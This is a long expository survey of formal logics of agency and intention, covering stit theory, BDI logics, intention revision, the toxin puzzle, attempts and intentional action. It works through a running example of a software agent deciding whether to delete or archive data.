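(◇[A]φ ∧ ◇[B]ψ) → ◇([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ)

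A can guarantee that the data is safe, so B cannot guarantee that it is lost. If B could, independence would require a history on which the data is both safe and lost, which is impossible. Likewise, A cannot guarantee the loss, because B can guarantee safety. Independence also implies that A cannot make B see to anything that was not already settled, which is a problem for modelling people who act through software.

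The group operator can apply to A and B even if they did not cooperate or know of each other. It can also apply to groups that include bystanders. If C was adjusting the office thermostat at m, then A, B and C together saw to it that the data was lost, since adding C's choice can only reduce the histories left open. Identifying who contributed requires finding the smallest group that guarantees the outcome, which here is A and B, but this does not settle how to divide responsibility between them.

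Who sees to it that the data is lost also depends on timing. Suppose again that B switched the backup off an hour before A acted, so that the data is lost on every history still open once A deletes it. Now A alone sees to it that the data is lost. B did not see to it an hour earlier, because A could still have archived the data or waited. Yet A gives the same command as before, with the same information and the same estimate of the risk. An agent can therefore see to it that data is lost without knowing it.

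### Knowing what one is doing

Belnap and Perloff, in *In the realm of agents*, state that stit theory entirely avoids treating actions as things in their own right. Critics can object that the theory then leaves out how an agent brings about a result. A frees the space by archiving on h₁ and by deleting on h₄, but [A](the space will be free) is true on both. We can add that on h₄ A also sees to it that the live copy is erased, but this gives a second result without stating that A freed the space by erasing the copy. Xu, in *Combinations of Stit and Actions*, responds directly to this problem with sentences that name an action as well as an agent and a result.

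Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, label choices with action types to define senses of agency and ability that take account of what the agent knows. An action type is a kind of action, such as betting on heads, that an agent can perform on different occasions. Each performance is a token.

Duijf and colleagues present two of Horty and Pacuit's examples. Someone places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and a second person bets on which side is showing. In one version the bettor knows how the coin lies, and in the other she does not. In both versions one of her two bets is sure to win, so ◇[bettor](she wins) is true, and she knows that it is true. But only the bettor who knows how the coin lies can win in the sense that matters to a gambler, because only she knows which bet to place.

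We can state the difference using action types. An agent sees to it that φ in the epistemic sense if an action of the type she actually performs would lead to φ at every moment she cannot tell apart from the actual one. If the coin lies heads up and the bettor knows this, she sees to it that she wins, in this sense, by betting on heads. If she does not know, she does not see to it in this sense, because she cannot rule out a moment at which the coin lies tails up and betting on heads would lose.

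In the case where B switched the backup off an hour early, A cannot distinguish the moment at which the backup is off from one at which it is on, and deleting leads to loss only if the backup is off. A therefore sees to the loss in the causal sense but not in the epistemic sense. A sees to it that the live copy is erased in both senses.

Duijf and colleagues reply that types are unnecessary. Horty and Pacuit assume that an agent can know only what is already settled at a moment. Her own choice is not settled, so she never knows anything about what she is doing. Without this assumption, the formula ◇K[A]φ, where K stands for "A knows that", expresses the epistemic sense of ability and gives the right answer in both coin examples. Duijf and colleagues also prove that any model with types can be turned into one without types that gives the same results.

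The proof counts against types only to a limited extent, because Duijf and colleagues use the types to decide which histories the agent can tell apart in the new model. A modeller who starts without types still has to judge when choices on two occasions are the same from the agent's point of view.

Knowledge also matters in Kenny's card example. According to Duijf and colleagues, someone who draws from a face-down pack has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, because drawing that card is one of her available actions. Kenny held that she may not be able to pick even a red card. The two claims are compatible if ability in Kenny's sense requires her to know which card to take. *Ability and knowledge* (Kuncová, Broersen and colleagues, 2025) continues this work, starting from the observation that people can know that they can guarantee a result without knowing how to do it.

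### Actions still in progress

Suppose archiving the data takes an hour. After half an hour, it is true that A is archiving the data, even if A later abandons the job. Müller argues that none of the three stit operators can express this. For each of them, "A sees to it that φ" implies φ, so if A was seeing to it that the data would be moved, the data must eventually be moved. Linguists call the underlying puzzle the imperfective paradox. "Carlos is building a house" can be true even if no house is ever built.

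Müller's solution is to add the agent's current strategy to the model. A strategy selects one of the agent's available choices at every moment. In his sense, A is seeing to it that φ if two conditions hold:

- φ is true on every history that A can reach by following its strategy from now on.
- φ is false on at least one history through the present moment.

The strategy sets defaults for A's later choices but does not force A to follow them. Halfway through the hour, the statement "A is archiving the data" is true because A would finish if it kept to its strategy. If A then stops, the earlier statement remains true. Müller describes the strategy as a link between the formal tree and our everyday talk of plans and intentions. The other stit operators lack this link because they depend only on which histories a choice leaves open.

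Strategies also change the account of refraining. A refrains from archiving, in this continuous sense, if it is not archiving but could adopt a strategy under which it would be archiving. Being able to do something without doing it is then no longer equivalent to seeing to it that one does not do it. Müller does not think this counts against his theory, because we rarely describe anyone as being in the middle of refraining.

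Müller's definition deals well with agents who give up, but less well with interruptions from outside. In one of his examples, John was crossing the street when a bus hit him. John's strategy did not guarantee that he would reach the other side, since he could follow it and still be hit. Müller concedes that perhaps nobody ever has a strategy that guarantees anything non-trivial in the real world. Someone peeling an apple ignores the possibility that the knife will break or an earthquake will strike. Müller therefore suggests that a model should include only the possibilities that matter in the context.

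### Acting without a guarantee

Leaving out remote possibilities does not help when the risk is real. The backup has a one in ten chance of being off, and nobody investigating the loss could leave that out. But as long as there is some risk, its size does not affect whether a stit formula is true. On h₃, [A](the data is safe) is false, and it would still be false if the backup were off nine times in ten or once in a million. By the same standard, someone who posts a letter does not see to it that it arrives, because the post occasionally loses letters.

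*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen, 2011) adds probabilities that represent an agent's beliefs about what other agents are choosing at the same moment, and uses them to define an attempt as the choice that makes success most likely. *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT* (Streit) uses a similar logic to reconcile two competing accounts of responsibility in cases with several agents.

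With these probabilities, we can replace the guarantee with a threshold k, and say that A sees to φ at that threshold if A's choice gives φ a probability of at least k. Deleting gives the data a 0.9 chance of being safe, so at a threshold of 0.9, A sees to it that the data is safe by deleting. At 0.95, only archiving or waiting would meet the threshold. We cannot yet apply this test to B, because the example does not include B's estimate of what A will do.

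With a threshold below 1, we can no longer infer φ from the statement that A sees to φ. The operator depends on A's choice and beliefs, which are the same on h₃ and h₄. At a threshold of 0.9, the statement that A sees to the data being safe is therefore true on both, even though the data is lost on h₄. To say that A did keep the data safe, we have to add that the data is in fact safe, and even then the result may be partly due to luck.

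## Intention as a commitment to future action

Stit formulas and probability thresholds describe A's choice at m, but A may have planned that choice hours earlier. Suppose m falls at midnight. The disk is already full the afternoon before, and A forms the intention to free the space that night. Six histories still pass through m, so the intention doesn't change what A can do there, but it should affect how A reasons and plans in the meantime.

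### Three roles of an intention

Bratman gives future-directed intentions three roles in an agent's reasoning:

- An intention sets a problem for planning. A has to work out how to free the space and when to start.
- It rules out conflicting intentions. A should not also agree to leave the disk untouched until morning.
- It makes the agent track its success. If archiving fails at midnight, A should notice and try again or find another way.

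A mere desire for free space need not play any of these roles. In *BDI Logics*, a survey of logics of belief, desire and intention, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) connect the roles with limited time. An agent that cannot recompute the best plan at every moment has to settle some questions early and leave them settled, so its intentions resist reconsideration. In their summary of Bratman, an agent abandons an intention only if the agent has achieved it, believes it impossible, or has abandoned another intention that it served.

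Intentions also become more detailed as each decision settles some questions and raises others. Someone who intends in autumn to visit Paris the next spring may later choose a weekend, then decide to take the train rather than fly, then choose the 7 a.m. train.

### Building intention from belief and preference

Bratman did not give his theory a formal semantics. Cohen and Levesque supplied one in *Intention is choice with commitment* by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. They define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising, since Bratman had argued against reducing intention to such terms.

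The definition uses Happ, the operator for performed actions from linear dynamic logic, and adds three operators for time. Fφ means that φ is true now or later, Gφ that φ is true from now on, and φ U ψ that φ stays true until ψ is. Bel φ means that φ is true in every world compatible with A's beliefs. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues present, the definition has four steps:

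1. **Goal.** Pref φ is true if φ is true in all the worlds that A chooses from among those it believes possible.
2. **Achievement goal.** AGoal φ = Pref Fφ ∧ Bel ¬φ
3. **Persistent goal.** PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (Bel φ ∨ Bel G¬φ))
4. **Intention.** Intend φ = PGoal φ ∧ Bel F∃α Happ(A:α, φ)

Let φ be "the space is free and it is still tonight". The deadline has to be part of φ because F means only "at some time". In the afternoon A believes that φ is false, and φ becomes true in every world A has chosen, so φ is an achievement goal. It is a persistent goal if A keeps it until A believes that φ is true or will never be true, for instance because the night has passed. A intends φ if A also believes that some action of its own will make φ true.

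Since A chooses among worlds it believes possible, Bel φ implies Pref φ. A therefore "prefers" that the sun will rise, along with any misfortune it regards as certain. Pref is closer to what A takes for granted when choosing than to what it likes. David Sadek proposed a weaker condition, which requires only that the chosen worlds overlap with the worlds A believes possible. A then need not prefer everything it believes, though it still cannot prefer the opposite of something it believes.

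Cohen and Levesque's original definition of a persistent goal also lets the agent drop the goal for some further reason, which they leave unspecified. Meyer and colleagues illustrate this with a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb the wall. When another student opens the door, the first drops his plan, although he has not climbed the wall and still could. Agent A would need the same freedom to drop its goal if an operator added a second disk at 9 p.m.

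Because of the word "until" in the third step, whether an agent has an intention now depends on what happens later. Two copies of A could be in the same state in the afternoon, and then one frees the space at midnight while a bug makes the other drop the goal at nine. By the definition, only the first intended in the afternoon to free the space, though no inspection at that time could have told them apart. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, points out that agents may be wrong about their own commitments because they need not be aware of this condition.

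The KARO framework, which Meyer and colleagues also describe, avoids the difficulty by giving each agent an agenda of actions it is committed to. Adding or removing an entry is itself an action, and an agent cannot remove an entry for an action it still intends for some purpose. A's commitments therefore depend on its present agenda.

Other authors changed the individual steps. According to Meyer and colleagues, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin replace the goal that φ be true with the goal that the agent come to believe φ. Suppose A wants a warning to reach B but knows that it will never find out whether the warning arrived. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, A could have this achievement goal while believing that it can never drop the goal, but under the revised definition A cannot have the goal.

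Sadek and Philippe Bretier instead strengthened the commitment, so that an agent wants to use every means it believes would work. Critics objected that such an agent would steal a car to reach Paris during a train strike. Herzig and Longin (2004) argue in *C&L intention revisited* that this definition and the original are both too strong, and propose a weaker one.

### Singh's objections and their repair

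Munindar Singh raised the best-known objections to Cohen and Levesque. One concerns their theorem that some persistent goals are bound to succeed. It applies to an agent that has φ as a persistent goal, is always right when it believes φ, and will not come to believe φ unattainable before dropping the goal. The proof also assumes that no agent keeps a goal for ever:

1. The agent will eventually drop the goal.
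2. Before it does, it must believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
3. The conditions exclude the second belief, so it believes that φ is true.
4. It is always right when it believes φ, so φ is true.

No action appears in any of these steps. In Singh's counterexample, which Creel quotes, Singh has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh never gives up hope of this and would not be mistaken about it, Kohl will get there, even if neither man does anything to bring it about.

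Singh's second objection is to Cohen and Levesque's separate definition of intending an action. On this definition, an agent intends an action when it has the persistent goal of having just done it, immediately after believing it was about to do it. An agent must believe that a persistent goal is currently false, so an agent that has just archived a batch of files cannot intend to archive again straight away.

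He also showed that an agent cannot hold two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how their steps will fit together. If A intends both to free the space and to install an update tonight, it would need to know the full order of steps before starting.

*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) fixes all three problems by attaching an expected outcome to each intended action. A lumberjack can then intend two identical chops in a row because he expects the second to make a deeper cut.

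They also distinguish weak and strong intentions. An agent weakly intends φ if it is committed to bringing φ about by some action of its own, whether or not it has a plan yet. It strongly intends φ if it also has a particular plan that it believes will succeed now. Agent A can hold two weak intentions all afternoon and decide the order of the steps as it goes.

The Kohl example requires a new assumption that an agent with a persistent goal it will not come to regard as hopeless must at some point form a strong intention to achieve it. This rules out endless procrastination, and the outcome no longer comes about without a plan. But the assumption also guarantees that the agent will find a plan it trusts for every such goal, which is hardly more plausible for Kohl and Everest than the original theorem.

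### Intention as a basic attitude

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, follow Bratman in treating intention as irreducible. Their logic has separate operators BEL, GOAL and INTEND. Rao and Georgeff (1995) later describe beliefs, desires and intentions as an agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, each possible world is a tree. Its branches are the agent's options, and the differences between trees reflect what the agent does not know. They compare this with a decision tree. Each arc leaving a chance node becomes a separate world, and each arc leaving a decision node becomes a branch within a world.

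The backup setting is a matter of chance for A, so A considers two worlds possible at m, each with three branches. Suppose A has the goal of freeing the space and has settled on deletion.

| | Backup on | Backup off |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds A believes possible | h₁, h₃, h₅ | h₂, h₄, h₆ |
| Worlds that fit its goal | h₁, h₃ | h₂, h₄ |
| Worlds that fit its intention | h₃ | h₄ |

INTEND(φ) is true if φ is true in all the intention worlds. Agent A therefore intends to free the space but does not intend to lose the data, because the data is safe on h₃. Each belief world must contain a goal world, and each goal world must contain an intention world, so an agent can intend only what it believes to be an option.

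This definition leaves open how long an agent keeps an intention. Rao and Georgeff describe three policies for this, using the operators optional and inevitable, their counterparts of ◇ and □.

| Agent | Keeps the intention until | Condition for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | it believes it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is an option | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional Fφ) |
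| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer an option among its goals | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional Fφ) |

If the operator adds a second disk at nine, only an open-minded A may drop its intention, and only if the new disk changes its goals. Rao and Georgeff also mention an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its chosen means.

Rao and Georgeff add an axiom that every agent eventually gives up each of its intentions. A blindly committed agent will then inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, even if its aim proves impossible and the belief is false. They acknowledge that results of this kind hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions, which is similar to Singh's complaint about Cohen and Levesque's theorem. Rao and Georgeff therefore also prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe that it has succeeded if it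 performs only intended actions and does not lose its beliefs while doing so. If its beliefs are also true, it will succeed.

### Intending without doing, and doing without intending

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent that intends φ believes it will bring φ about, but this belief may be false. For example, A may intend all afternoon to free the space and still wait at m because its process has crashed, in which case events follow h₅ or h₆.

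Rao and Georgeff make the connection closer for basic actions that the agent intends to do at once:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

Here does(e) holds whether the agent succeeds or fails at e. A bank robbery that succeeds, one that fails, and one that the thief never attempts have different consequences, so the logic distinguishes all three. Under the axiom, an agent that intends an action will try it, but whether it succeeds depends on the environment. Meyer and colleagues consider even this too strict, since an agent might sensibly postpone what it intends. The axiom doesn't apply to the intention A formed in the afternoon, because that intention concerned a later time.

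The converse fails in both theories. Rao and Georgeff state that their axiom does not prevent an agent from doing things it does not intend. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, Happ(A:delete, lost) can be true without A ever having the loss as a goal. On h₄, A may have intended to delete the live copy, but it did not intend to lose the data.

### Foreseen consequences

On h₄, A did not know that the data would be lost. To test whether agents intend what they foresee, suppose instead that the backup has been off all week and A knows it. A intends to erase the live copy to free the space, and is certain that this will destroy the data.

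By Bratman's three roles, A does not intend the loss. A makes no plans to ensure it, and if the data somehow survived, A would not try again to destroy it. The standard example in the literature is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. She does not intend the pain. A logic of intention should therefore reject this principle:

(Intend φ ∧ Bel(φ → ψ)) → Intend ψ

Cohen and Levesque do reject it, but only in the later steps of their definition. If an agent has φ as a goal and believes φ → ψ, it also has ψ as a goal, because it chooses only worlds it believes possible. But the loss is not a persistent goal if A might drop it before believing either that the data is lost or that it never will be. A would do so on learning at nine that B has kept another copy, because A would then stop expecting the loss.

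Rao and Georgeff object that this does not help if the agent never stops believing that the side effect will occur. In A's case, if it expects the loss throughout and deletes at midnight, it has the loss as an achievement goal until it believes the data is lost. It also believes that its own action will cause the loss, so the definition implies that A intended it.

If the disk instead becomes permanently read-only at eleven, A drops both goals. It does not believe that the loss is impossible, since a fire could still destroy the data, so under the definition it did not intend the loss. A's intention in the afternoon would therefore depend on whether the disk worked at midnight. Creel and colleagues keep this part of the definition in their repaired theory, and admit that it avoids unwanted side effects "for the wrong reasons".

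In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent's intention worlds can include worlds that the agent does not believe possible. We can therefore include a world in which A erases the copy and the data stays safe. Since the data is then not lost in all of A's intention worlds, A does not intend the loss, even if A firmly expects it.

This blocks the inference, but it does not explain why the loss is a side effect. The modeller could leave out the extra world, and A would then intend the loss. The modeller could also add a world in which the space becomes free without any erasure, and A would no longer intend to erase the copy, although that is how it plans to free the space. The logic lets us treat means and side effects differently, but it gives us no way to determine which is which. We can try to distinguish them with a causal model, by asking how A would have chosen if the loss had not depended on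 its choice.

Rao and Georgeff's agents also intend every logical truth, such as that the disk is either full or not full. Their logic shares this defect with other normal modal logics, which evaluate an attitude by checking whether a sentence is true in all the relevant worlds. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) instead propose representing the agent's cognitive state directly, and argue that the resulting model is much simpler.

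### Little Nell

Drew McDermott's "Little Nell" problem concerns an agent that trusts its own plans. Nell is in mortal danger, and a rescuer intends to save her. He is confident that his plan will work, so he believes she will be safe. But if she will be safe, he seems to have no reason to rescue her, so he drops the plan.

The same could happen to A. At six it plans to archive the data at midnight and predicts that the disk will have space in the morning. At seven it finds that the disk won't be full in the morning and cancels the job. At eight it finds that the disk will be full and schedules the job again.

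Cohen and Levesque's definition does not itself permit the mistake. A may drop the goal when it believes that the space is free now, but not merely because it believes that the space will be free. The fourth step even requires A to believe that it will succeed. But Meyer and colleagues warn that theories with a single future give a contradictory or unintuitive account of the case unless one is very careful, because Nell is already safe in that future.

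In a branching-time model, the rescuer believes only that Nell is safe on some branch. Since she dies on other branches, he still has a reason to act. Rao and Georgeff add that such an agent can reason that it will achieve its goal if it does what it intends and may fail otherwise.

This answer leaves A with a rather weak belief, that the disk might have space by morning. To schedule a large download for then, A needs to rely on the space being there while remembering that this depends on its own plan.

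### Intentions in a database

In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating intention revision as a database management problem. A planner decides what to do, and a database stores the agent's beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, develop a logic for this view, in which an intention is a pair (a, t) of an action and a time. They criticize earlier theories for concentrating on commitment to goals and neglecting when the agent would fulfil them. In their example, a household robot named Bobby puts off every task until just before its deadline and arrives at the grocery store minutes after it has closed.

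The database contains two kinds of belief. Strong beliefs do not depend on what the agent intends. Weak beliefs follow from the agent's strong beliefs together with its planned actions. If A stores the intention (archive, midnight), it weakly believes that the space will be free in the morning, and it can plan the download on that basis. If A cancels the archiving, it loses that weak belief.

This gives a more direct answer to the Little Nell problem. A should use only its strong beliefs to decide whether it still needs to archive, and these do not support the conclusion that there will be space in the morning. The prediction that made the plan look unnecessary is a weak belief that depends on the plan.

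Preconditions work differently from results. Archiving requires the archive storage to be online at midnight. Agent A need not believe that the storage will be online, but A cannot keep the intention if it believes that the storage won't be. Van Zee and colleagues call such a precondition an assumption of the plan. This requirement is weaker than Bratman's demand that an agent's means and ends fit together, and it suits an agent that must accept tasks before it knows all the circumstances.

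An agent must also be able to carry out all of its intentions. Bobby can afford groceries or cleaning equipment but not both, so the logic has preconditions for sequences of actions as well as for single ones. If Bobby learns that it has no money, it must drop the intention to buy food. It must then drop the belief that it will be able to cook, and perhaps further plans that relied on cooking.

Requiring only that intentions be coherent can have disturbing results. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that Bobby intends to buy food now and equipment later, but has too little money for both and could rob a bank in between. The two intentions are then coherent, and if no other course of events allows both purchases, the database may imply that Bobby will rob the bank. The planner has to determine whether that is acceptable, since the database checks only for coherence.

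The logic also excludes actions whose effects are uncertain or depend on the circumstances. The loss of the data when A deletes is one such circumstance-dependent effect, so the modeller would have to omit it or split deletion into two actions with different preconditions.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) is about whether a person can intend to do something they expect not to do. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would receive the money before the time came to drink and could keep it even if you didn't drink, so you would then have no reason to drink. Since you can predict this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could form the intention. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and that a reward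 for merely having an intention is not such a reason.

Suppose the operator credits A with 20 if at midnight it intends to leave the disk full at noon the next day. Nothing A does at noon can change whether it gets the credit. Waiting will then be worth 0 and deleting 10, so A expects to delete.

Cohen and Levesque's theory implies that A cannot earn the credit. If A believes that it will not wait at noon, it does not wait in any of the worlds it can choose, so waiting cannot be its goal. This is also Kavka's verdict, but here it follows from what A believes about its future, with no appeal to reasons.

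Rao and Georgeff's conditions are easier to satisfy. They require A to believe that waiting at noon is an option, which it does. Their logic describes the future only as optional or inevitable, so it has no formula for the belief that A could wait but won't. The pair (wait, noon) is also a coherent entry under the database view, because A's expectation that it will change its mind is not a belief about what is possible.

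But an entry that A expects to delete at one minute past midnight would not play Bratman's three roles. A would not plan its morning around a full disk or turn down tasks that need the space at noon. If a state must play these roles to be an intention, storing the pair is not enough to give A one.

A blindly committed agent might earn it. If A were designed to keep its intentions even when they no longer served its goals, it could expect at midnight to wait at noon. It would end up with 20, while an agent that refused the offer and deleted at noon would end up with 10. So whether an agent can form such an intention may depend on how firmly it keeps the intentions it has. These logics can describe that firmness, but they do not explain what would give an agent a reason to form the intention. Rao and Georgeff explicitly leave the formation of intentions by deliberation for other work.

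## Trying, succeeding and acting intentionally

At midnight A acts on its plan by sending a delete command to the storage system. If the system rejects the command, A has done more than intend to delete the live copy but has not deleted it. A logic needs the notion of an attempt to describe this case.

### Attempts and preconditions

Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, present a Logic of Intention and Attempt based on Cohen and Levesque's theory. They keep its single future and its operators for belief and preference, but they treat attempts as more basic than performed actions. The logic adds two expressions:

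- Att(i:α, φ) means that agent i attempts α and φ is true afterwards.
- Pre(α) states the preconditions of α. Kicking a ball, for example, requires a free leg.

A performed action is an attempt whose preconditions hold:

Happ(i:α, φ) = Att(i:α, φ) ∧ Pre(α)

If I try to raise my arm and it is neither paralysed nor tied, I raise it. If it is paralysed, nothing happens. If someone has tied it down, it may move a few centimetres, but I still fail to raise it.

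The definition includes a form of "do implies can", since Happ(i:α, ⊤) implies Pre(α). It also includes a limited converse, that an agent that attempts a feasible action performs it. Because Pre(α) can be true when nobody attempts α, the logic can express that A was able to archive the data and had no means of restoring it, which Happ alone could not.

However, "can" has a narrow meaning here. Because there is only one history, no formula can express that A could have attempted something it did not attempt. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders may have a free hand and still be unable even to try to pick one up.

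The axiom of intentional attempt connects attempts with goals:

Pref Att(i:α, ⊤) ↔ Att(i:α, ⊤)

If an agent has the goal of attempting α now, it attempts α. This resembles Rao and Georgeff's axiom for immediate intentions. The converse also holds, so an agent never attempts α without having that goal.

Lorini and colleagues define a present-directed intention to do α as Pref Happ(i:α, ⊤). Two results follow:

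- An agent that intends to do α now attempts it. Performing α includes attempting it, so the agent also has the attempt as a goal, and by the axiom it makes the attempt.
- An agent cannot intend an action that it believes infeasible. Whatever it believes is true in all the worlds it prefers, so Pre(α) would have to be both true and false in those worlds.

An agent can try to do something without intending to succeed. In an example from Alfred Mele, Brett promises Belton fifty dollars for trying to solve a chess problem within five minutes, whether or not he solves it. The promise gives Belton a reason to try, but he need not intend to solve it.

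### A refused command

Suppose an administrator locks the disk against deletion at eleven without telling A. A sends the delete command at midnight, and the storage system rejects it. Here Pre(delete) is the sentence "the disk is unlocked".

| Statement | Formula | At midnight |
|---|---|---|
| A intends to delete now | Pref Happ(A:delete, ⊤) | true |
| A attempts to delete | Att(A:delete, ⊤) | true |
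| Deletion is feasible | Pre(delete) | false |
| A deletes | Happ(A:delete, ⊤) | false |

Without Att, linear dynamic logic could state only that A did not delete, which is also true if A waits.

A failed attempt can still have effects. Lorini and colleagues describe a gunman who points a gun at a victim and attempts to pull the trigger. This frightens the victim even if the gunman's hand is not free to pull it, so they call the fright a "stable" effect. Wounding the victim is a "successful" effect because it requires a loaded gun as well as a free hand. An "intrinsic" effect, such as a raised arm, requires exactly the preconditions of the action.

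In A's case, a log entry recording the request would be a stable effect, since it appears even when the system refuses. The erasure of the live copy is an intrinsic effect of deleting. The loss of the data is a successful effect but not an intrinsic one, because it also requires the backup to be off.

Lorini and colleagues extend their axiom to sequences of actions that involve no perception. A football-playing robot whose goal is to turn right, advance and shoot will attempt all three even if another player blocks it. Likewise, if A plans to delete the copy and then report that the disk has space, without checking in between, it will attempt both, and because the deletion fails, the report will be false.

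Whether A has failed also depends on what the modeller treats as a basic action, one that an agent performs simply by attempting it. Turning on a light is a complex action, because the agent does it by flipping a switch and relies on the electric circuit for the rest. If sending the command is A's basic action, A has succeeded at that and failed only at the complex action of deleting. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*, a later paper by Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, builds a model of agency from attempt and control, and uses these to define the Chellas stit. In those terms, A attempted to change whether the live copy exists but did not control it.

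### Doing something knowingly and intentionally

Broersen's *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011) uses stit logic to separate what an agent objectively does, what it knows or believes it is doing, and what it intentionally does. His motivation comes from criminal law, which distinguishes acting purposefully from acting knowingly.

At the objective level, [A]φ means that A sees to it that φ. K[A]φ means that A does so knowingly, and I[A]φ means that A does so intentionally. Kuncová and colleagues illustrate knowing action with the example of Brox, who wants to regain control of his account. He cannot tell which of two situations he is in, but using his laptop would work in both, so if he uses it, he knowingly regains control.

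Two principles connect the levels:

- I[A]φ → K[A]φ
- K[A]φ → [A]φ

Neither holds in reverse, as the loss of the data shows in cases where the backup is already off when A deletes the data.

| Case | Objectively | Knowingly | Intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A does not know that the backup is off | yes | no | no |
| A knows, and deletes to free the space | yes | yes | no |
| A knows, and deletes to destroy the data | yes | yes | yes |

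The middle row describes a side effect. Cohen and Levesque had to ask whether A would keep the data loss as a persistent goal. Broersen instead asks how A's knowledge of what it is doing relates to its intention in doing it, and his account allows A to destroy the data knowingly but not intentionally.

However, the levels do not show which known results are side effects. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* offers a test. An action has at least partly failed if an intended effect does not occur, but its success does not depend on whether a side effect occurs. By this test, the loss in the middle row is a side effect, because A would have freed the space whether or not the loss occurred.

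A logic may also extend an agent's intentions without appealing to what the agent knows. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) counts a logic as having the side-effect problem if it validates any of four principles that extend an intention to further propositions. In *Intentions*, a chapter on multiagent systems, Singh grants that people do not intend everything their intentions logically entail. For artificial agents, he still accepts the inference from intending something to intending what it entails, partly because a designer can require an agent to work out its priorities before acting and then hold it responsible for whatever it does.

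The refused command does not fit the two principles as they stand. The copy is still there, so A cannot knowingly see to it that the copy is erased, and therefore cannot do so intentionally. Broersen therefore models unsuccessful action by replacing knowledge with the weaker attitude of belief. A can then believe that it is erasing the copy, and intend to, while the copy remains in place.

### Attempts as the best available choice

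In his probabilistic stit logic, Broersen defines an attempt as the choice that makes success most likely. Agents in this logic always know their own choice, so an attempt fails because of what other agents choose. For example, someone tries to open a door, believing that nobody is holding it shut, and fails because another person is holding it.

Broersen determines whether a choice is an attempt by comparing it with the other available choices, because having some chance of success is not enough. If it were, a choice with a 0.3 chance of bringing about φ and a 0.7 chance of bringing about ¬φ would be an attempt at both. Buying a lottery ticket can still be an attempt to win the jackpot, however small the chance.

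Under this definition, deleting in the original example is plausibly not an attempt to keep the data safe, since it gives a 0.9 chance of safety while archiving and waiting give certainty. Strangely, though, it is an attempt to lose the data, because it gives a 0.1 chance of loss and the other options give none. A does not aim to lose the data, but the definition does not take aims into account. It also seems to require too much effort, since someone who could buy two lottery tickets but buys only one would not be attempting to win.

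The refused command is also difficult for Broersen's account, because his agents assign probabilities only to choices that others really have at the same moment. The administrator locked the disk an hour before A acted, so the copy is not erased on any history through m. All of A's options then have zero chance of erasing it, and sending the command is no more of an attempt than waiting. The modeller can avoid this by treating the refusal as a choice the storage system makes at midnight. The Logic of Intention and Attempt needs no such change, because it allows A to falsely believe that the disk is unlocked.

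### The nephew and the pedestrian

Roderick Chisholm described a man who intends to do something and does it, but not intentionally. In a version of the case, Louis intends to kill his uncle and is driving to his uncle's house. The thought of what he is about to do makes him so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His intention led to his uncle's death, but the killing was an accident.

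*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which defines intention using causal models, also concludes that Louis did not intentionally cause the death, whether it is described as the pedestrian's or his uncle's. Louis did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so he did not want to run the pedestrian over.

An agent can therefore intend an action and perform it without performing it intentionally. Causalist philosophers add that the intention must cause the action in the right way, and they call the wrong ways deviant. *What we know when we act* points out that the phrase "in the right way" leaves unexplained much of what the theory has to explain. It contrasts the causalist tradition with Anscombe's, in which someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing as she does it.

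Dynamic logic and stit logic can describe the killing but have no operator for the intention. Cohen and Levesque's logic can express both, but it does not distinguish the accident from a murder. Whether Louis hits his uncle by accident or recognises him and aims the car at him, Louis intends that his uncle be dead, and his uncle is dead after Louis's action.

In *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) criticise Cohen and Levesque for omitting a causal connection between the agent's action and the goal. If I want it to be sunny and I have breakfast just before sunrise, Cohen and Levesque's definition may imply that I intend it to be sunny. Herzig and Lorini propose that an agent intends a result only if the agent believes that others, including nature, will not bring it about. This condition excludes the sunrise case but not the case of Louis, who may well believe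 that his uncle will live unless he kills him.

The Logic of Intention and Attempt correctly implies that Louis is not attempting to kill anyone at the moment of the collision. His goal at that moment is to kill his uncle later, at the house. He does not have the goal of killing anyone right then, so by the axiom he is not attempting to.

But suppose Louis recognises his uncle in the road and decides to accelerate. The decision unnerves him so much that his foot jerks down on the pedal before he can press it deliberately. He has the goal of accelerating now, so the axiom implies that he attempts it, and because the car is working he also performs it. The logic therefore treats the jerk as an intentional action. The axiom requires the goal and the attempt to occur together, but it does not require the goal to cause the attempt in the right way.

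Donald Davidson's climber is a similar case. He wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber had no alternative at that point, and that an agent with only one feasible action does not intend it. The same argument would apply to Louis's jerking foot, but it does not explain the original accident if Louis could still have driven more carefully.

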